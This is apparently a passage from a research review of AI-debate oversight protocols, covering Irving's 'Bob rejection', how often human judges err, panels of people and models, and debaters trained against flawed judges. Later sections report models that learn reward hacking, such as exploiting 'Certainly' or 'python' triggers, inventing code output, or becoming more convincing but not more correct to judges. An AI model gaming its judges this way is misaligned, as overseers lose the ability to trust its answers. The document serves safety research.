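The reference distribution μ gives the probability of each question. If the error fraction ε is 0.005, H is wrong on at most one in 200 questions drawn from μ. Claim G is meant for cases where designers don't know which questions H gets wrong. If they know that people are bad at long multiplication, for example, they can give those questions to a calculator.

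In the protocol, Alice tries to convince the judge that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Bob can also override some of the judge's answers, a power called Bob rejection. He chooses a classifier R that labels every possible question 0 or 1, and he may replace the judge's answer to any question labelled 1 with any answer he likes. R may label at most a fraction ε of questions 1, measured over μ.

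Bob will use this power to win, whether or not Alice is right. It still protects against false claims, because he can use it to correct the judge. Suppose Alice's claim is false and N accepts it only because H makes mistakes. Under claim G, the questions H gets wrong make up at most ε of μ, so Bob can label exactly those questions 1 and give the true answer to each. N then works from correct answers and rejects the claim. Bob may find an easier way to win, but this one is always available.

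For Alice to win, her claim has to pass under every rewriting that the rules allow. Let H′ be any oracle that differs from H on at most a fraction ε of μ. Then

Alice wins if and only if N(H′) accepts her claim for every such H′

Alice needs an argument that is, in Irving's words, "robust to an ε-fraction of errors". None of Bob's rewritings can defeat such an argument. Without one, some rewriting defeats whatever she says, and a Bob with unlimited computing power will find it. Bob chooses R before Alice presents her argument, but being able to pick an argument that R doesn't defeat gives her no advantage, because she can always combine several arguments into one by claiming that at least one of them holds.

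This reasoning holds regardless of how the judge's errors are related. In the nineteenth century, most physicists believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium that supposedly carried light waves. Bowkis and colleagues use this belief as an example of poor judgement across a whole field. A panel of those physicists would have agreed on the wrong answer to every question that took the aether for granted. Bob could rewrite all of those answers at once, as long as together they fit within his allowance.

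### Twenty leaf questions

Suppose a claim rests on 20 leaf questions, each with probability 0.001 under μ, and ε is 0.005. Bob can then rewrite up to five answers. If the judge answers all 20 questions in Alice's favour and the claim needs only a majority, she still wins by at least 15 to 5. If the claim needs all 20, Bob can defeat it by rewriting one answer.

The table shows what happens to the majority argument when the judge's answers are less favourable.

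| Judge's answers, for and against Alice | After Bob rewrites five | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 0 | 15 to 5 | Alice |
| 16 to 4 | 11 to 9 | Alice |
| 15 to 5 | 10 to 10 | Bob |
| 11 to 9 | 6 to 14 | Bob |

Alice needs 16 favourable answers, the smallest number that rules out false claims. If her claim is false, at most ten of the 20 true answers favour her. Under claim G, the judge can mistakenly add at most five more, for a total of 15.

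True claims are harder to defend, because the judge's real errors and Bob's rewrites both count against Alice. Suppose all 20 answers should favour her, but the judge gets five wrong. Bob then rewrites another five, which leaves her with ten, and she loses. To be certain of winning with a true claim, Alice needs an argument that can survive about twice the share of errors that claim G allows.

The number of supporting questions matters less than their total probability under μ. If each of the 20 questions had probability 0.0001, Bob could rewrite 50 answers, enough to reverse all 20.

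### Which questions count?

Irving calls the protocol misleading as stated because it doesn't specify the distribution μ. μ could be a natural distribution, such as the questions people normally receive, or the induced distribution of questions that trained debaters bring before the judge. These could be very different, and most of the induced distribution could fall within the small fraction of natural questions on which people are wrong.

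For example, suppose there are 100,000 equally likely natural questions and people share errors on 500 of them, so their error fraction ε is 0.5%. If debaters learn to end 90% of their debates on those 500 questions, spread evenly among them, the same judges are wrong in 90% of debates. More generally, if debaters make no question more than c times as common as it naturally is, judges are wrong in at most c × ε of debates. Here c is 180. If c were 10, judges would be wrong in at most 5% of debates.

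Irving concludes that a low error rate on natural questions is not enough for safety. Whether Bob rejection helps depends on whether claim G and Bob's allowance refer to the same distribution. The table applies a 0.5% allowance to the example.

| Claim G holds for | Bob's allowance covers 0.5% of | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Natural questions | Natural questions | False claims lose, but Bob can overturn the judge in 90% of debates |
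| Natural questions | Questions that debaters bring | Bob can correct very few of the judge's errors, so false claims can win |
| Questions that debaters bring | Questions that debaters bring | False claims lose and Bob has little power, but claim G is much harder to believe |

Developers can always find out the induced distribution by watching trained debaters, but they may not know the natural one. Even so, knowing which questions come up doesn't show which answers are wrong, so claim G remains an assumption in either case. The induced distribution also changes whenever further training changes how the debaters play, so an error rate measured earlier may no longer apply.

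### Using a copy of Bob as the classifier

Even if everyone agreed on μ, Bob could not simply hand over his classifier. It has to label every possible question, and there are more than 10³⁰ possible questions of just 100 bits, or about a dozen characters. Irving gets around this with a technique from cross-examination, a form of debate in which one side can question an earlier copy of the other. The protocol then has four steps:

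1. Alice and Bob receive the question for debate.
2. The system saves a snapshot of Bob, called Cliff. To find out whether R labels a question 1, the system asks Cliff whether he rejects it.
3. The system draws questions from μ and checks that Cliff does not reject too many.
4. Alice and Bob debate. If a question reaches the judge and Cliff rejects it, Bob can set the answer.

The system resets Cliff to the snapshot after every question, so he can't reject a question at one point in the debate and accept it at another. Alice and Bob both act after the snapshot and know what Cliff will do. Alice can therefore build her argument from questions he accepts.

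The check in step 3 takes little effort because Cliff answers the questions instead of a person. If ε is 0.005 and the system draws 10,000 questions, Cliff will reject at most about 50 if he stays within the limit and about 100 if he rejects at twice the limit. A cut-off of 75 would rarely give the wrong result in either case.

But Cliff could pass this check and still make it impossible for Alice to win. If μ is a natural distribution, questions from deep inside a debate, such as ones that mention "subclaim 14", may look unlike anything in μ. Cliff could reject all of these questions and almost nothing else without breaking the rules, because they are rare under μ. To have a chance, Alice would need to argue from questions that resemble the ones people normally answer.

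Before Alice says anything, Cliff must know which answers Bob will want to overturn anywhere in the tree of possible arguments. Irving leaves this difficulty unsolved. It might be possible to construct Cliff gradually as the debate moves down the tree, but Irving doesn't know how, because the judge can face the same question in different branches.

Suppose one branch of an argument about a drug concerns clinical trials, another concerns laboratory studies, and both depend on whether a blood test is reliable. Bob could divide his allowance between the branches and decide what to reject when he reaches each one. If the blood test counts against his allowance in both branches, he may use up the allowance before he has corrected all the errors permitted under claim G. If it counts only once, his decision about the test in the clinical branch has to match the one he would have made in the laboratory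 branch. But a debate follows a single path, so he never made a decision in the laboratory branch.

Limited computing power also weakens the equilibrium. If the debaters must be small circuits, the result can account only for sets of questions that someone can describe efficiently. Bob might reject every question that contains a double negative, but he could not reject thousands of questions with nothing in common. Irving's intuition is that "something meaningful can still be said", but he is not confident. A dishonest Alice would have the same limits, but her task may be easier. She needs to find only enough errors for one argument, while Cliff has to anticipate every argument she might make.

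### How could anyone measure the error fraction?

In a comment on Irving's essay, Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about AI alignment, asked how to choose ε. Irving wants an assumption that experiments can verify, but many of the questions people would have to answer have no known correct answer to compare theirs with.

Irving replied that more resources sometimes produce more accurate answers. Teams of experts with plenty of time could answer a sample of questions from μ, and researchers could compare their answers with those of ordinary judges. This is a reasonable start because Claim G depends only on the overall share of errors, not their locations, so the sample need not be enormous. If the judges agreed with perfectly accurate experts on all 600 randomly drawn questions, researchers could be about 95% confident that the judges' error fraction was below 0.5%.

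However, the comparison misses any errors that the experts share. If ordinary judges are wrong on 1.5% of questions and the experts make the same mistakes on 1%, the two groups disagree on only 0.5%. Researchers would then underestimate ε by a factor of three. The method also requires them to know μ, which Irving admits is hard.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest two kinds of test that could partly fill the gap: tasks that experts find easy to judge and non-experts find hard, and completed research whose results appeared after an AI model's training cutoff. Both have known answers. For questions that no expert can answer, researchers would still have to assume that people make errors at a similar rate.

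Irving also suggested choosing ε by what is competitive instead of what is safe. Developers would raise it until the system stopped making progress on some task, such as AI safety research, and then lower it slightly. In the example with 20 questions, Alice needs 16 favourable answers when ε is 0.005 and all 20 when it is 0.009. At 0.01 she can't win. A developer might therefore settle on 0.008.

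Tuning the value this way would give about as much protection as the task allows, but it doesn't measure how often judges are wrong. If the true error fraction is 2% and the chosen value is lower, a false claim can still pass undetected. Irving himself says that the option "isn't amazing". It offers a practical way to choose a value, but no way to know whether that value is high enough, which was Dai's question.

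It also makes the level of protection depend on how much inefficiency developers will accept. Irving told 80,000 Hours in a June 2026 interview that alignment methods that work may be slower and more expensive than ones that don't. He thought developers might be able to use a method two to ten times slower during a temporary pause in AI development, but that this would be hard in a race between companies. Such a race would also push developers towards a lower ε.

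### Can Bob always rewrite the decisive answer?

Dai's second objection is more damaging. He replaces the judge with a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that reports whether any given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no ordinary program can do this in every case. The debate is about whether a program T stops, and μ makes every program equally likely. One question to the oracle would settle the debate, but Bob can change the answer.

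Alice could ask about other programs whose behaviour bears on T, but these are also a tiny fraction of all programs. If ε is 0.005, for instance, Bob can rewrite the answers for about five million of the roughly one billion programs that are 30 bits long. Alice probably loses unless she can prove her claim without the oracle.

Dai was unsure how relevant the analogy was, and asked whether Bob chooses his classifier after seeing the question, which he does in the version with Cliff. Irving's reply addressed only how to set ε.

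It seems to apply to human judges too. In a majority argument where every answer favours Alice, Bob has to reverse half of her support, so she is safe only if her supporting questions make up more than 2ε of μ, or 1% when ε is 0.005. If μ covers everything that people normally ask, all the questions about one drug make up far less than 1% of it, so Bob could change the judge's view of every study published on the drug.

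Alice can hardly ever win with a broad μ, but a narrower one would give her a better chance. If μ covered only the questions that arise in reviewing drug trials, 20 questions might well have a probability of 0.001 each. But claim G would then require judges to be right on 99.5% of questions within that subject. A single bias about the subject, such as too much trust in a common blood test, could easily make them wrong on more than 0.5% of them, so claim G is a riskier assumption when μ is narrow.

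Making Bob choose his classifier before he sees the question would stop him from aiming his rewrites at that question, but it would also remove his strong reason to choose the judge's real errors. He could still choose them, since they don't depend on the question. But he would use his allowance wherever it won the most debates, which might mean attacking common true claims and letting some false ones through.

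### The cost in true claims

Bob rejection protects against false claims by rejecting any claim without redundant support, including true ones. If a claim depends on a single question whose probability under μ is at most ε, Bob always wins, even though the judge would answer 99.5% of such questions correctly.

The earlier list with the smudged number shows both the benefit and the drawback. If Alice falsely says that the total is 110, Bob can restore the 9 that the judge misreads and win. But if she correctly says 100, Bob can also win by changing any of the eight numbers. The honest debater whose argument had 128 essential leaves lost 72% of the time before, and now loses whenever Bob can rewrite even one leaf.

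Mathematical proofs have the same weakness, because one false step can invalidate everything after it. A computer can check a formal proof without human answers, but few arguments outside mathematics can be formalised. Claims that rest on one decisive experiment also fail until other evidence supports them, even if the experiment was sound.

If Alice loses while defending a true claim, the protocol doesn't have to declare the claim false. Developers could run it twice, with Alice defending the claim once and its opposite once. If she loses both times, the system can return no answer. Prover-estimator debate has a similar limit, since Buhl and colleagues say it returns no answer to unstable queries. Giving no answer is much safer than giving a wrong one, but a system that left most important questions unanswered would be of little use for supervising AI research.

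Alice can sometimes add redundancy by rephrasing questions, as Chen and colleagues suggest. If she asks the same thing in 20 wordings, each with probability 0.001, and relies on the majority answer, Bob can overturn only five answers. This is safe if claim G is true, because judges can then be wrong about at most five of the wordings. But a misconception that persists across wordings would make claim G false, and the extra wordings would then help a dishonest Alice too. New evidence from a different source would be better, though it takes more work to find.

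### Work since 2025

As of December 2026, it seems no published work proves, extends or tests Bob rejection itself. UK AISI cites Irving's essay in its open problem about an estimator that could block trap questions. A year after the essay, Bowkis and colleagues, including Irving, wrote that current oversight protocols assume a single person can give a clear and correct judgement on each subtask. Irving told 80,000 Hours that researchers could not yet prove, even in a toy model of superintelligent AI, that scalable oversight would work.

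The closest formal result is probably the one by Chen and colleagues. They too require the output to survive a fraction ε of changed answers, but they measure the fraction over the computation's own questions, so they don't need to choose μ. With 20 questions and ε at 0.25, for example, the output must survive any five changes. If a changed answer leads to different questions, those questions don't count as further changes.

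One of their protocols commits the AI to a full list of questions and answers, then checks 2/ε of the answers at random. In the example, ε is 1/4, so the protocol makes eight checks. If more than a quarter of the answers are false, the chance that all eight checks miss them is at most about 10%. But the protocol checks the answers against H, the human judgements, so it can catch an AI that misreports those judgements but can't detect errors in the judgements themselves. Chen and colleagues leave open which real oversight tasks are robust enough.

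The sensitivity limit in the protocol by Li and colleagues also rules out fragile arguments, such as a majority of 50 out of 99 papers. In the example with 20 questions, a limit of 4 would accept a majority argument with 14 favourable answers, whereas Bob rejection requires 16. The thresholds differ because Li and colleagues assume the judge is always right. If only ten answers should favour Alice and the judge wrongly adds four, the total reaches 14 and their rule accepts the false claim.

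They also prove that their protocol is close to the best possible for any method that treats human judgement as a black box, using people's answers without any information about how they reach them. Any such method needs at least 58 answers to be right 95% of the time when the sensitivity is 4 at each of three levels. They conclude that further progress requires relaxing the black-box assumption, though they doubt anyone could do this by writing out human judgement as a program.

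Bob rejection might benefit from a much less ambitious finding. Under Claim G, every question is equally open to suspicion, so Bob can attack whichever ones Alice needs. If psychologists could show that nearly all shared errors fall into a few recognisable kinds of question, such as those about small probabilities, the rules could let Bob rewrite only those questions. A true claim could then win even if it rested on a single question of another kind.

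## Do larger, more diverse or deliberating panels help?

Bob rejection is meant to limit the damage from people's errors. Developers could instead try to reduce the errors by changing who sits on a panel and how its members combine their views. UK AISI lists several such remedies as open questions, including pooling several people's ratings, giving confident ratings more weight, and letting people talk before they rate. In the experiments so far, voting may have helped people a little, and discussion made them more confident but no more accurate. Panels of different AI models were less diverse than they look.

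### Ten topics and 507 people

The main evidence about people comes from Carro and colleagues, who had 507 participants judge claims about ten scientific and technical topics. Each participant first chose between two general statements, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has built a reliable one. The researchers kept the numbers of people with true and false general beliefs roughly equal. Participants then chose between two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it only funded some research and gave up.

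Most participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of up to 100 words each, and chose again. The debaters did not know what the judges believed. No subject expert had checked the statements, so a few of the answers counted as right could be wrong.

Among the 92 people who judged alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% because about 21% switched from the wrong answer to the right one, while only 4% switched the other way. Among the 80 people who tried consultancy, slightly more switched to the wrong answer than to the right one. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73, more than it did with debate (58 to 68).

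### What did voting add?

Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three after the experiment, each from people who had read the same debate. No one had voted as part of a panel, so they worked out what each group would have decided. The table compares these groups with people who judged individually, some of whom later discussed the debate.

| Who judged | Before debate | After debate | After discussion |
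|---|---|---|---|
| One person (92 people) | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Majority of three (72 groups) | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Confidence-weighted vote of three (same groups) | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| One person, then discussion with other people (127 people) | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| One person, then discussion with two AI models (105 people) | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

The majority vote improved by 19.4 points, but this figure combines the effects of debate and pooling. Of the 216 people in the groups, 19.9% switched to the right answer and 6.9% to the wrong one, so debate raised individual accuracy by 13 points. The remaining 6.4 points are about what majority rule would produce by itself, because it lowers accuracy when people are right less than half the time and raises it when they are right more than half the time. Suppose that three people err independently, and each is right 46% of the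 time before a debate and 59% after it. Their majority is right about 44% of the time before the debate, two points below their individual accuracy, and 63% after it, four points above.

A better test of whether panels help is to compare the accuracy of panels and individuals after the debate. Majorities of three were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 57.6% for individuals in the single-judge experiment and 61.3% for individuals in a larger pooled sample. The panels were therefore between one and five points better, but with only 72 of them, the margin of error on their score is about 11 points either way. The benefit of voting could easily be zero, and how strongly the three people's errors were correlated can't be determined from these figures.

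### When most of the panel starts with the same false belief

In half of the 72 groups, most members held the false general belief. Debate raised the accuracy of these groups from 19.4% to 41.7%, so it corrected many shared mistakes, but they were still wrong more often than right. Accuracy in the other groups rose from 66.7% to 83.3%.

This suggests choosing panel members who start from different beliefs. The results for single judges give a rough idea of how much mixing a panel would need. People with the false general belief went from 20.0% accuracy to 44.4%, and those with the true one from 61.7% to 70.2%. If a share s of a large panel holds the true belief, most of its votes are right when

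before the debate: 0.200(1 − s) + 0.617s > 0.5, so s must be above about 72%

after the debate: 0.444(1 − s) + 0.702s > 0.5, so s must be above about 22%

On these figures, a well-informed minority is enough after a debate but not before one. The thresholds are approximate because each group had fewer than 50 people and the accuracies are averages over questions of varying difficulty. On some questions, even a panel with many well-informed members would get the wrong answer.

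Choosing members this way also requires knowing which belief divides people. This is easy when the experimenter has written down the two beliefs, but much harder when nobody has noticed the misconception. For a bias such as anchoring, there may be no group of unbiased people to recruit.

### Can confidence reveal a trap question?

When a panel splits 80 to 20, the votes alone don't show whether the question is ordinary or a trap, but the judges' confidence might. If judges who fall for a trap tend to feel unsure, while those who avoid it know why, giving confident votes more weight would correct some shared errors.

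Carro and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 61.3% to 74.0% when they kept only the judgements made with a confidence of at least 75. At a threshold of 85, accuracy was 75.0%, but only 27.6% of the judgements remained.

The advantage in actual votes was small. After the debate, confidence-weighted voting was right in 47 of the 72 groups, compared with 45 for a simple majority. It was also two groups ahead before the debate, so both methods gained 14 groups. The methods may differ so little partly because a lone dissenter can rarely outvote the other two judges. If each vote counts in proportion to stated confidence, the dissenter has to be more confident than the other two combined, for example at 90 against 40 and 45.

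Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy in the experiments with detective stories and with AI answers that people researched online. Even in the single-judge debates run by Carro and colleagues, people with the false general belief ended up slightly more confident than those with the true one (70 versus 66), though they were much less accurate.

Confidence weighting probably works when people can tell that they are guessing. When they are confident in a misconception, it gives the misconception more weight. UK AISI also suggests giving less weight to people whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. Like weighting by accuracy, this needs a record of past answers, which would have to include the kind of question that misleads them.

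### Does it help to talk it over?

Unlike a vote, discussion could in principle let one panel member tell the others about an objection that neither debater raised.

In the experiment, 127 people gave individual verdicts and then discussed the debate in small online groups for three to ten minutes. Seven switched from the right answer to the wrong one and six switched the other way, so accuracy barely changed, but average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Carro and colleagues had reason to expect discussion to help, because Navajas and colleagues found in 2018 that even a minute of discussion in small groups improved collective estimates. A longer discussion, or one in which somebody had relevant knowledge, might have changed more minds. The increase in confidence is a concern for any panel that weights votes by confidence, and it would be sensible to record everyone's vote before the discussion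 starts.

Another 105 people each discussed the debate with two AI models, which the researchers had told to defend opposite answers. Their accuracy rose by three points, which could be due to chance. This did not really test a mixed jury, because the researchers chose the models' positions and did not count the models' votes. According to Carro and colleagues, Abels and Lenaerts (2025) found that mixed crowds of people and models did better than crowds of only people or only models. Whether this is true of debate judges is unknown.

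### Panels of AI models

Carro and colleagues also ran panels of language models, though the results may not apply to people. They told each model to hold either the true or the false general belief, and gave one belief a one-judge majority, either two to one or four to three. In most panels, every judge was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4.

Increasing the panel from three judges to seven did not significantly improve any method. Simple voting was right 53.8% of the time with three judges and 56.3% with seven. However, the design left larger panels little room to improve, because half the panels of each size had a majority with the false belief, and the majority nearly always prevailed. Three-judge panels voted correctly 95.5% of the time when most members had the true belief and 12.1% when most had the false one, so overall accuracy was bound to be near 50%. This clearly illustrates shared error,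 but it doesn't show how larger panels of randomly drawn judges would perform.

The models also responded to debate differently from people. In three-judge panels of Claude Sonnet 4 that later held a discussion, debate raised the accuracy of judges with the true belief from 91.2% to 97.1%. It lowered the accuracy of those with the false belief from 10.9% to 3.9%, whereas people with a false belief had become more accurate. Confidence was misleading in these models too. Among judges with the true belief, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 83 to 89% of the time, compared with only 10 to 37% among judges with the false belief.

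### Yielding to the majority

Discussion made these models conform. In three-judge panels of identical models, judges in the minority after the debate changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for those in the majority. When the rules required a consensus, 54% of minority judges gave in. This reduced the panels' accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, mostly because panels with a true-belief majority, which had been right 92.6% of the time, fell to 81.9%. (The researchers counted a failure to agree as a wrong answer, which accounts for some of the loss.)

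Minority judges did not yield more readily when they were wrong. In the three-judge panels without a consensus rule, they abandoned a right answer 26% of the time and a wrong one 18% of the time. This difference could be due to chance.

Diverse panels did better. Carro and colleagues assembled them from five models made by three companies and gave each judge a persona with traits such as religion and political affiliation. In panels of seven, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, and judges in the minority now switched to the majority's answer more often when they were wrong than when they were right. In panels of three, the improvement was smaller and not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

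The cause of the improvement is unclear because the diverse panels differed from the uniform ones in both their models and their personas. The diverse panels were also more accurate before the debate, at 61.3% against 50.5%, and their judges less reliably followed the instruction to hold a false belief. Some of the apparent benefit of diversity may come from including models that were harder to mislead. Carro and colleagues did not test voting without discussion in diverse panels, so they could not show whether diversity makes the votes themselves less correlated.

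### Do different models make different mistakes?

Evidence from outside debate suggests that combining different models in a panel may not help much. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested how well 16 small language models could tell right answers from wrong ones in mathematics, science and general reasoning. The models saw a reference answer, so the task was easier than judging a debate. The best single model was right 89.55% of the time. The best of the ten possible three-model panels drawn from the top five models was right 89.61% of the time.

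That difference of 0.06 points is about 39 of the 64,824 judgements. Three independent judges of similar accuracy would have reached about 97%. Laddha and colleagues conclude that the top judges share most of their mistakes. This is perhaps unsurprising, since all five came from two model families. Choosing judges for accuracy alone may well produce a panel of closely related models.

The nine models in Kohli's experiment came from seven families, but the panel was equivalent to only about two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time. On two of the three main datasets, the best single model beat the panel, by 6.5 and 2.5 points, though this comparison is slightly unfair to the panel because nobody knows which judge is best until they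 have checked the answers. The correlation between pairs of models ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, so some combinations are much better than others. Developers have to measure the models' errors to find those combinations, because knowing which companies made the models is not a good substitute.

Discussion did not help the models in *SLMJURY* either. Every group that critiqued and revised its verdicts did worse than its strongest member did alone. When the judges initially disagreed, a judge with the right answer gave it up in 35 to 40% of cases.

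### Learning how to combine the judges

If some judges share errors and others don't, a voting rule that accounts for this can do better than a simple majority. Suppose two judges always give the same answer and are right 70% of the time, while a third errs independently and is right 80% of the time. A simple majority always follows the pair, so it is right 70% of the time. Weighting each judge by accuracy doesn't help, because the pair together still outweighs the third judge. A rule that counts the pair as one vote, then weights by accuracy, would follow the third judge and be right 80% of the time.

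*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) proves that weighted majority voting, the best rule for independent judges, can do worse than other rules when hidden common factors influence several judges. A better rule helps only if at least one judge is outside the group that shares the error.

*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) examined how contaminated training ratings affect a learned rule for combining judges' scores, though not in debate. Ten model judges scored answers on qualities such as truthfulness and clarity, and the researchers trained two small models to predict an overall rating from the ten scores. A language model, rather than real people, supplied the overall ratings by playing 14 characters, including a child, a professor and a chief executive. Without contamination,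 the learned rules explained about 58% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 50% for a simple average of the judges' scores.

Sprejer and colleagues then distorted a growing share of the training ratings in one of three ways. Random noise of up to three points did little damage, and the rules still explained more than 50% of the variation when 30% of the ratings were noisy. Consistently rating too high or too low did more harm, and scale compression, in which raters squeeze a scale of 0 to 10 into 2 to 8, did the most. When half the ratings were distorted in either of these last two ways, the rules explained less than 40% of the variation.

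These distortions would matter less in a debate, where a judge only has to pick the winner. A judge who compresses the scale or adds two points to everything still gives the better argument the higher score. A bias that favours the wrong side on particular questions would be damaging, but this experiment did not include one.

When Sprejer and colleagues distorted the ten judges' scores instead of the training ratings, the learned rules held up much better than the simple average. These distortions also preserved each judge's ranking of the answers. A learned rule can correct for a judge who is always harsh, but it would have much more trouble with one who judges most questions well but is fooled on a few.

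### A debater who studies the panel

Adding more judges of the same kind or using robust averages reduces only random error. Recruiting people with different starting beliefs, or selecting models whose measured mistakes differ, can make errors less correlated, but neither method has yet been tested directly with debate judges. Weighting judgments by confidence can help or hurt. Discussion tends to make judges more alike, so it is worth the loss of independence only if it brings in new information.

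All of this assumes that the questions and arguments stay the same when the panel changes. But a debater trying to win would look for errors the new panel still makes.

Suppose three judges assess the earlier tree of 128 leaf questions, and each is wrong on 1% of them. A tenth of each judge's errors are common to all three, and the rest are independent. An opponent who knows where the errors are can then defeat a true claim about 15% of the time, compared with 72% if the judges shared every error and 4% if they shared none. Diversity therefore helps a great deal, but roughly four fifths of the questions the opponent can still exploit fool all three judges. The average correlation between judges does not measure how easily a debater can find those questions.

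A debater may not need the judges to share an error to win a majority. With three judges, it has to mislead two, and it can use a different argument for each. A long speech might contain a technical-sounding point for a judge who trusts jargon and an appeal to common sense for one who doesn't.

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of a debater that optimises against a whole panel. Carro and colleagues gave their debaters no special training. A modest first experiment could let a debater see a panel's past verdicts, generate many candidate arguments, and keep those it expects to win a majority. Running it with both a uniform panel and a diverse one would show how much of the benefit of diversity remains when a debater optimises against the panel.

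## What do debaters learn when they are trained against a flawed judge?

A debater can find a panel's weaknesses through training alone, without deliberately studying the panel. In reinforcement learning, the debater tries several answers, the judge scores them, and each update makes the better-scoring answers a little more likely. After thousands of updates, the debater mostly produces what the judge tends to reward. In all the experiments described here, the judge is a language model or a checking program, so they show what training against a flawed judge can do, but not how quickly it would happen with human judges.

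### Random errors slow learning, shared errors redirect it

Suppose a judge accepts a fraction a of wrong answers and rejects a fraction b of right ones, and these mistakes have nothing to do with what the answers say. A right answer then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong answer earns a. The difference is

J = 1 − a − b

If a and b are both 20%, J is 0.6, so training still favours right answers, but only 60% as strongly as it would with an error-free judge. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that a model trained with such random errors improves when J is above zero and gets worse when J is below zero. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment that reversed the rewards on 40% of questions. The model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% when every reward was correct. But another model collapsed when only 30% were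 reversed.

Now suppose the judge makes no random errors but accepts any answer that uses a certain trick, such as a confident opening phrase. At first, the system uses the trick in 1% of its answers, all of them wrong, and gets half of its other answers right. The judge is therefore 99% accurate initially. Answers with the trick always earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0.5 on average. If each round of training multiplies the odds of using the trick by the ratio of these rewards, the odds double every round. After ten rounds, 91% of the answers use the trick, and the judge wrongly accepts all of them.

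A panel of judges helps only if its members fall for different tricks. Suppose the reward is the share of judges who accept an answer, a share s of them fall for a trick, and ordinary answers are right with probability p. Each round of training then multiplies the debater's odds of using the trick by s/p, so the trick spreads only if s is greater than p. When p is 0.5, a trick that fools 20% of judges dies out and one that fools 80% takes over. On harder questions, where p is 0.1, even the trick that fools 20% spreads.

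In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors like these in a program that checked sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, then trained small language models against it. The table shows the accuracy of one of the models, which reached 85.6% with a correct checker.

| Planted error | What happened in training |
|---|---|
| Moderate random error | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
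| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower learning while the model dropped the format |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Progress stalled after about 50 steps, when the checker was accepting almost everything |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Accuracy levelled off at 64.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Accuracy fell to 0.6% |

"Certainly" and "python" had such different effects because each came with a different habit. When the model used "Certainly", it still worked through the sum. When it used "python", it wrote imitation computer code and made up the output. The model didn't learn to exploit a trigger word that worked only half the time, which is roughly what the s/p rule predicts for a trick that fools only some of the judges.

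The checker's error rate before training did not reliably predict the outcome, since accuracy could collapse even when the checker had accepted very few wrong answers at the start. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reaches a more reassuring conclusion, but its controlled experiments sampled new errors each time the model was given a question. The paper acknowledges that these experiments "do not model persistent verifier blind spots", and the errors human judges share are persistent in this sense.

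### Training with no opponent

Training can exploit a judge's natural errors as thoroughly as planted ones. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a language model answer school mathematics problems and judge its own answers without an answer key. Zhou then trained the model to favour the kind of answer it had accepted. After two rounds, the model accepted 94% of its own answers, up from 72%, but its accuracy had stayed at about 20%.

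Accuracy was this low because Zhou stopped the model from reasoning at length, to leave room for errors. The judge's pass rate can exceed the true accuracy, A, by at most 1 − A, a limit reached when the judge accepts every answer. Here the limit was about 0.8 and the actual gap was 0.74. In a test where the model could reason at length and began at 84% accuracy, the gap was only 0.09. Exploitation is therefore most dangerous on questions that the system usually gets wrong, as in the example with the trick.

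The wrong answers contained arithmetic errors, but they were shorter than before, neatly set out and free of obvious tricks. They also fooled models that had played no part in the training.

| Model judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
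| Unanimous panel of the first three | 44% | 55% |

The unanimous panel accepted an answer only if all three models did, but it still accepted 55% of the wrong answers in the most favourable of three runs (the average was 65%). Three independent judges with the same individual error rates would have accepted 24% of the wrong answers before training and 47% after it. So training, which made all three models worse at once, contributed more to the panel's later failure than the correlation between them did. A developer who had measured only the correlation would have had little warning of that failure.

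Zhou then used the panel's unanimous verdict as the reward. This raised the share of wrong answers the panel accepted from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by a fourth model, which had no role in the reward, from 56% to 85%. Zhou also proves that if the judges all respond to the same impression of plausibility, an answer that looks right enough to every judge will pass under any voting rule, unless extra votes in its favour can count against it.

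One change that did work was making the judge write down its own solution before using the model's answer. It then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when it was merely told to recompute. But this judge could solve 93% of the problems. On programming tasks, a smaller judge that usually couldn't solve the problem did slightly worse when it had to commit to a solution first. So the remedy is weakest on questions people can't answer themselves, which is where they most need debate.

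Exploitation was also not inevitable. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a model from another family, the judge's pass rate rose in three of five runs and stayed about the same in the other two. The closest evidence on human judges is from Wen and colleagues (2025), cited by Zhou, who found that training on human feedback can teach models to mislead human evaluators. Neither experiment included an opposing debater.

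### What an opponent changed

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tests whether an opponent can stop this decline. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. It could solve about two thirds of the problems, slightly more than the larger model could at the start, but the larger model soon overtook it.

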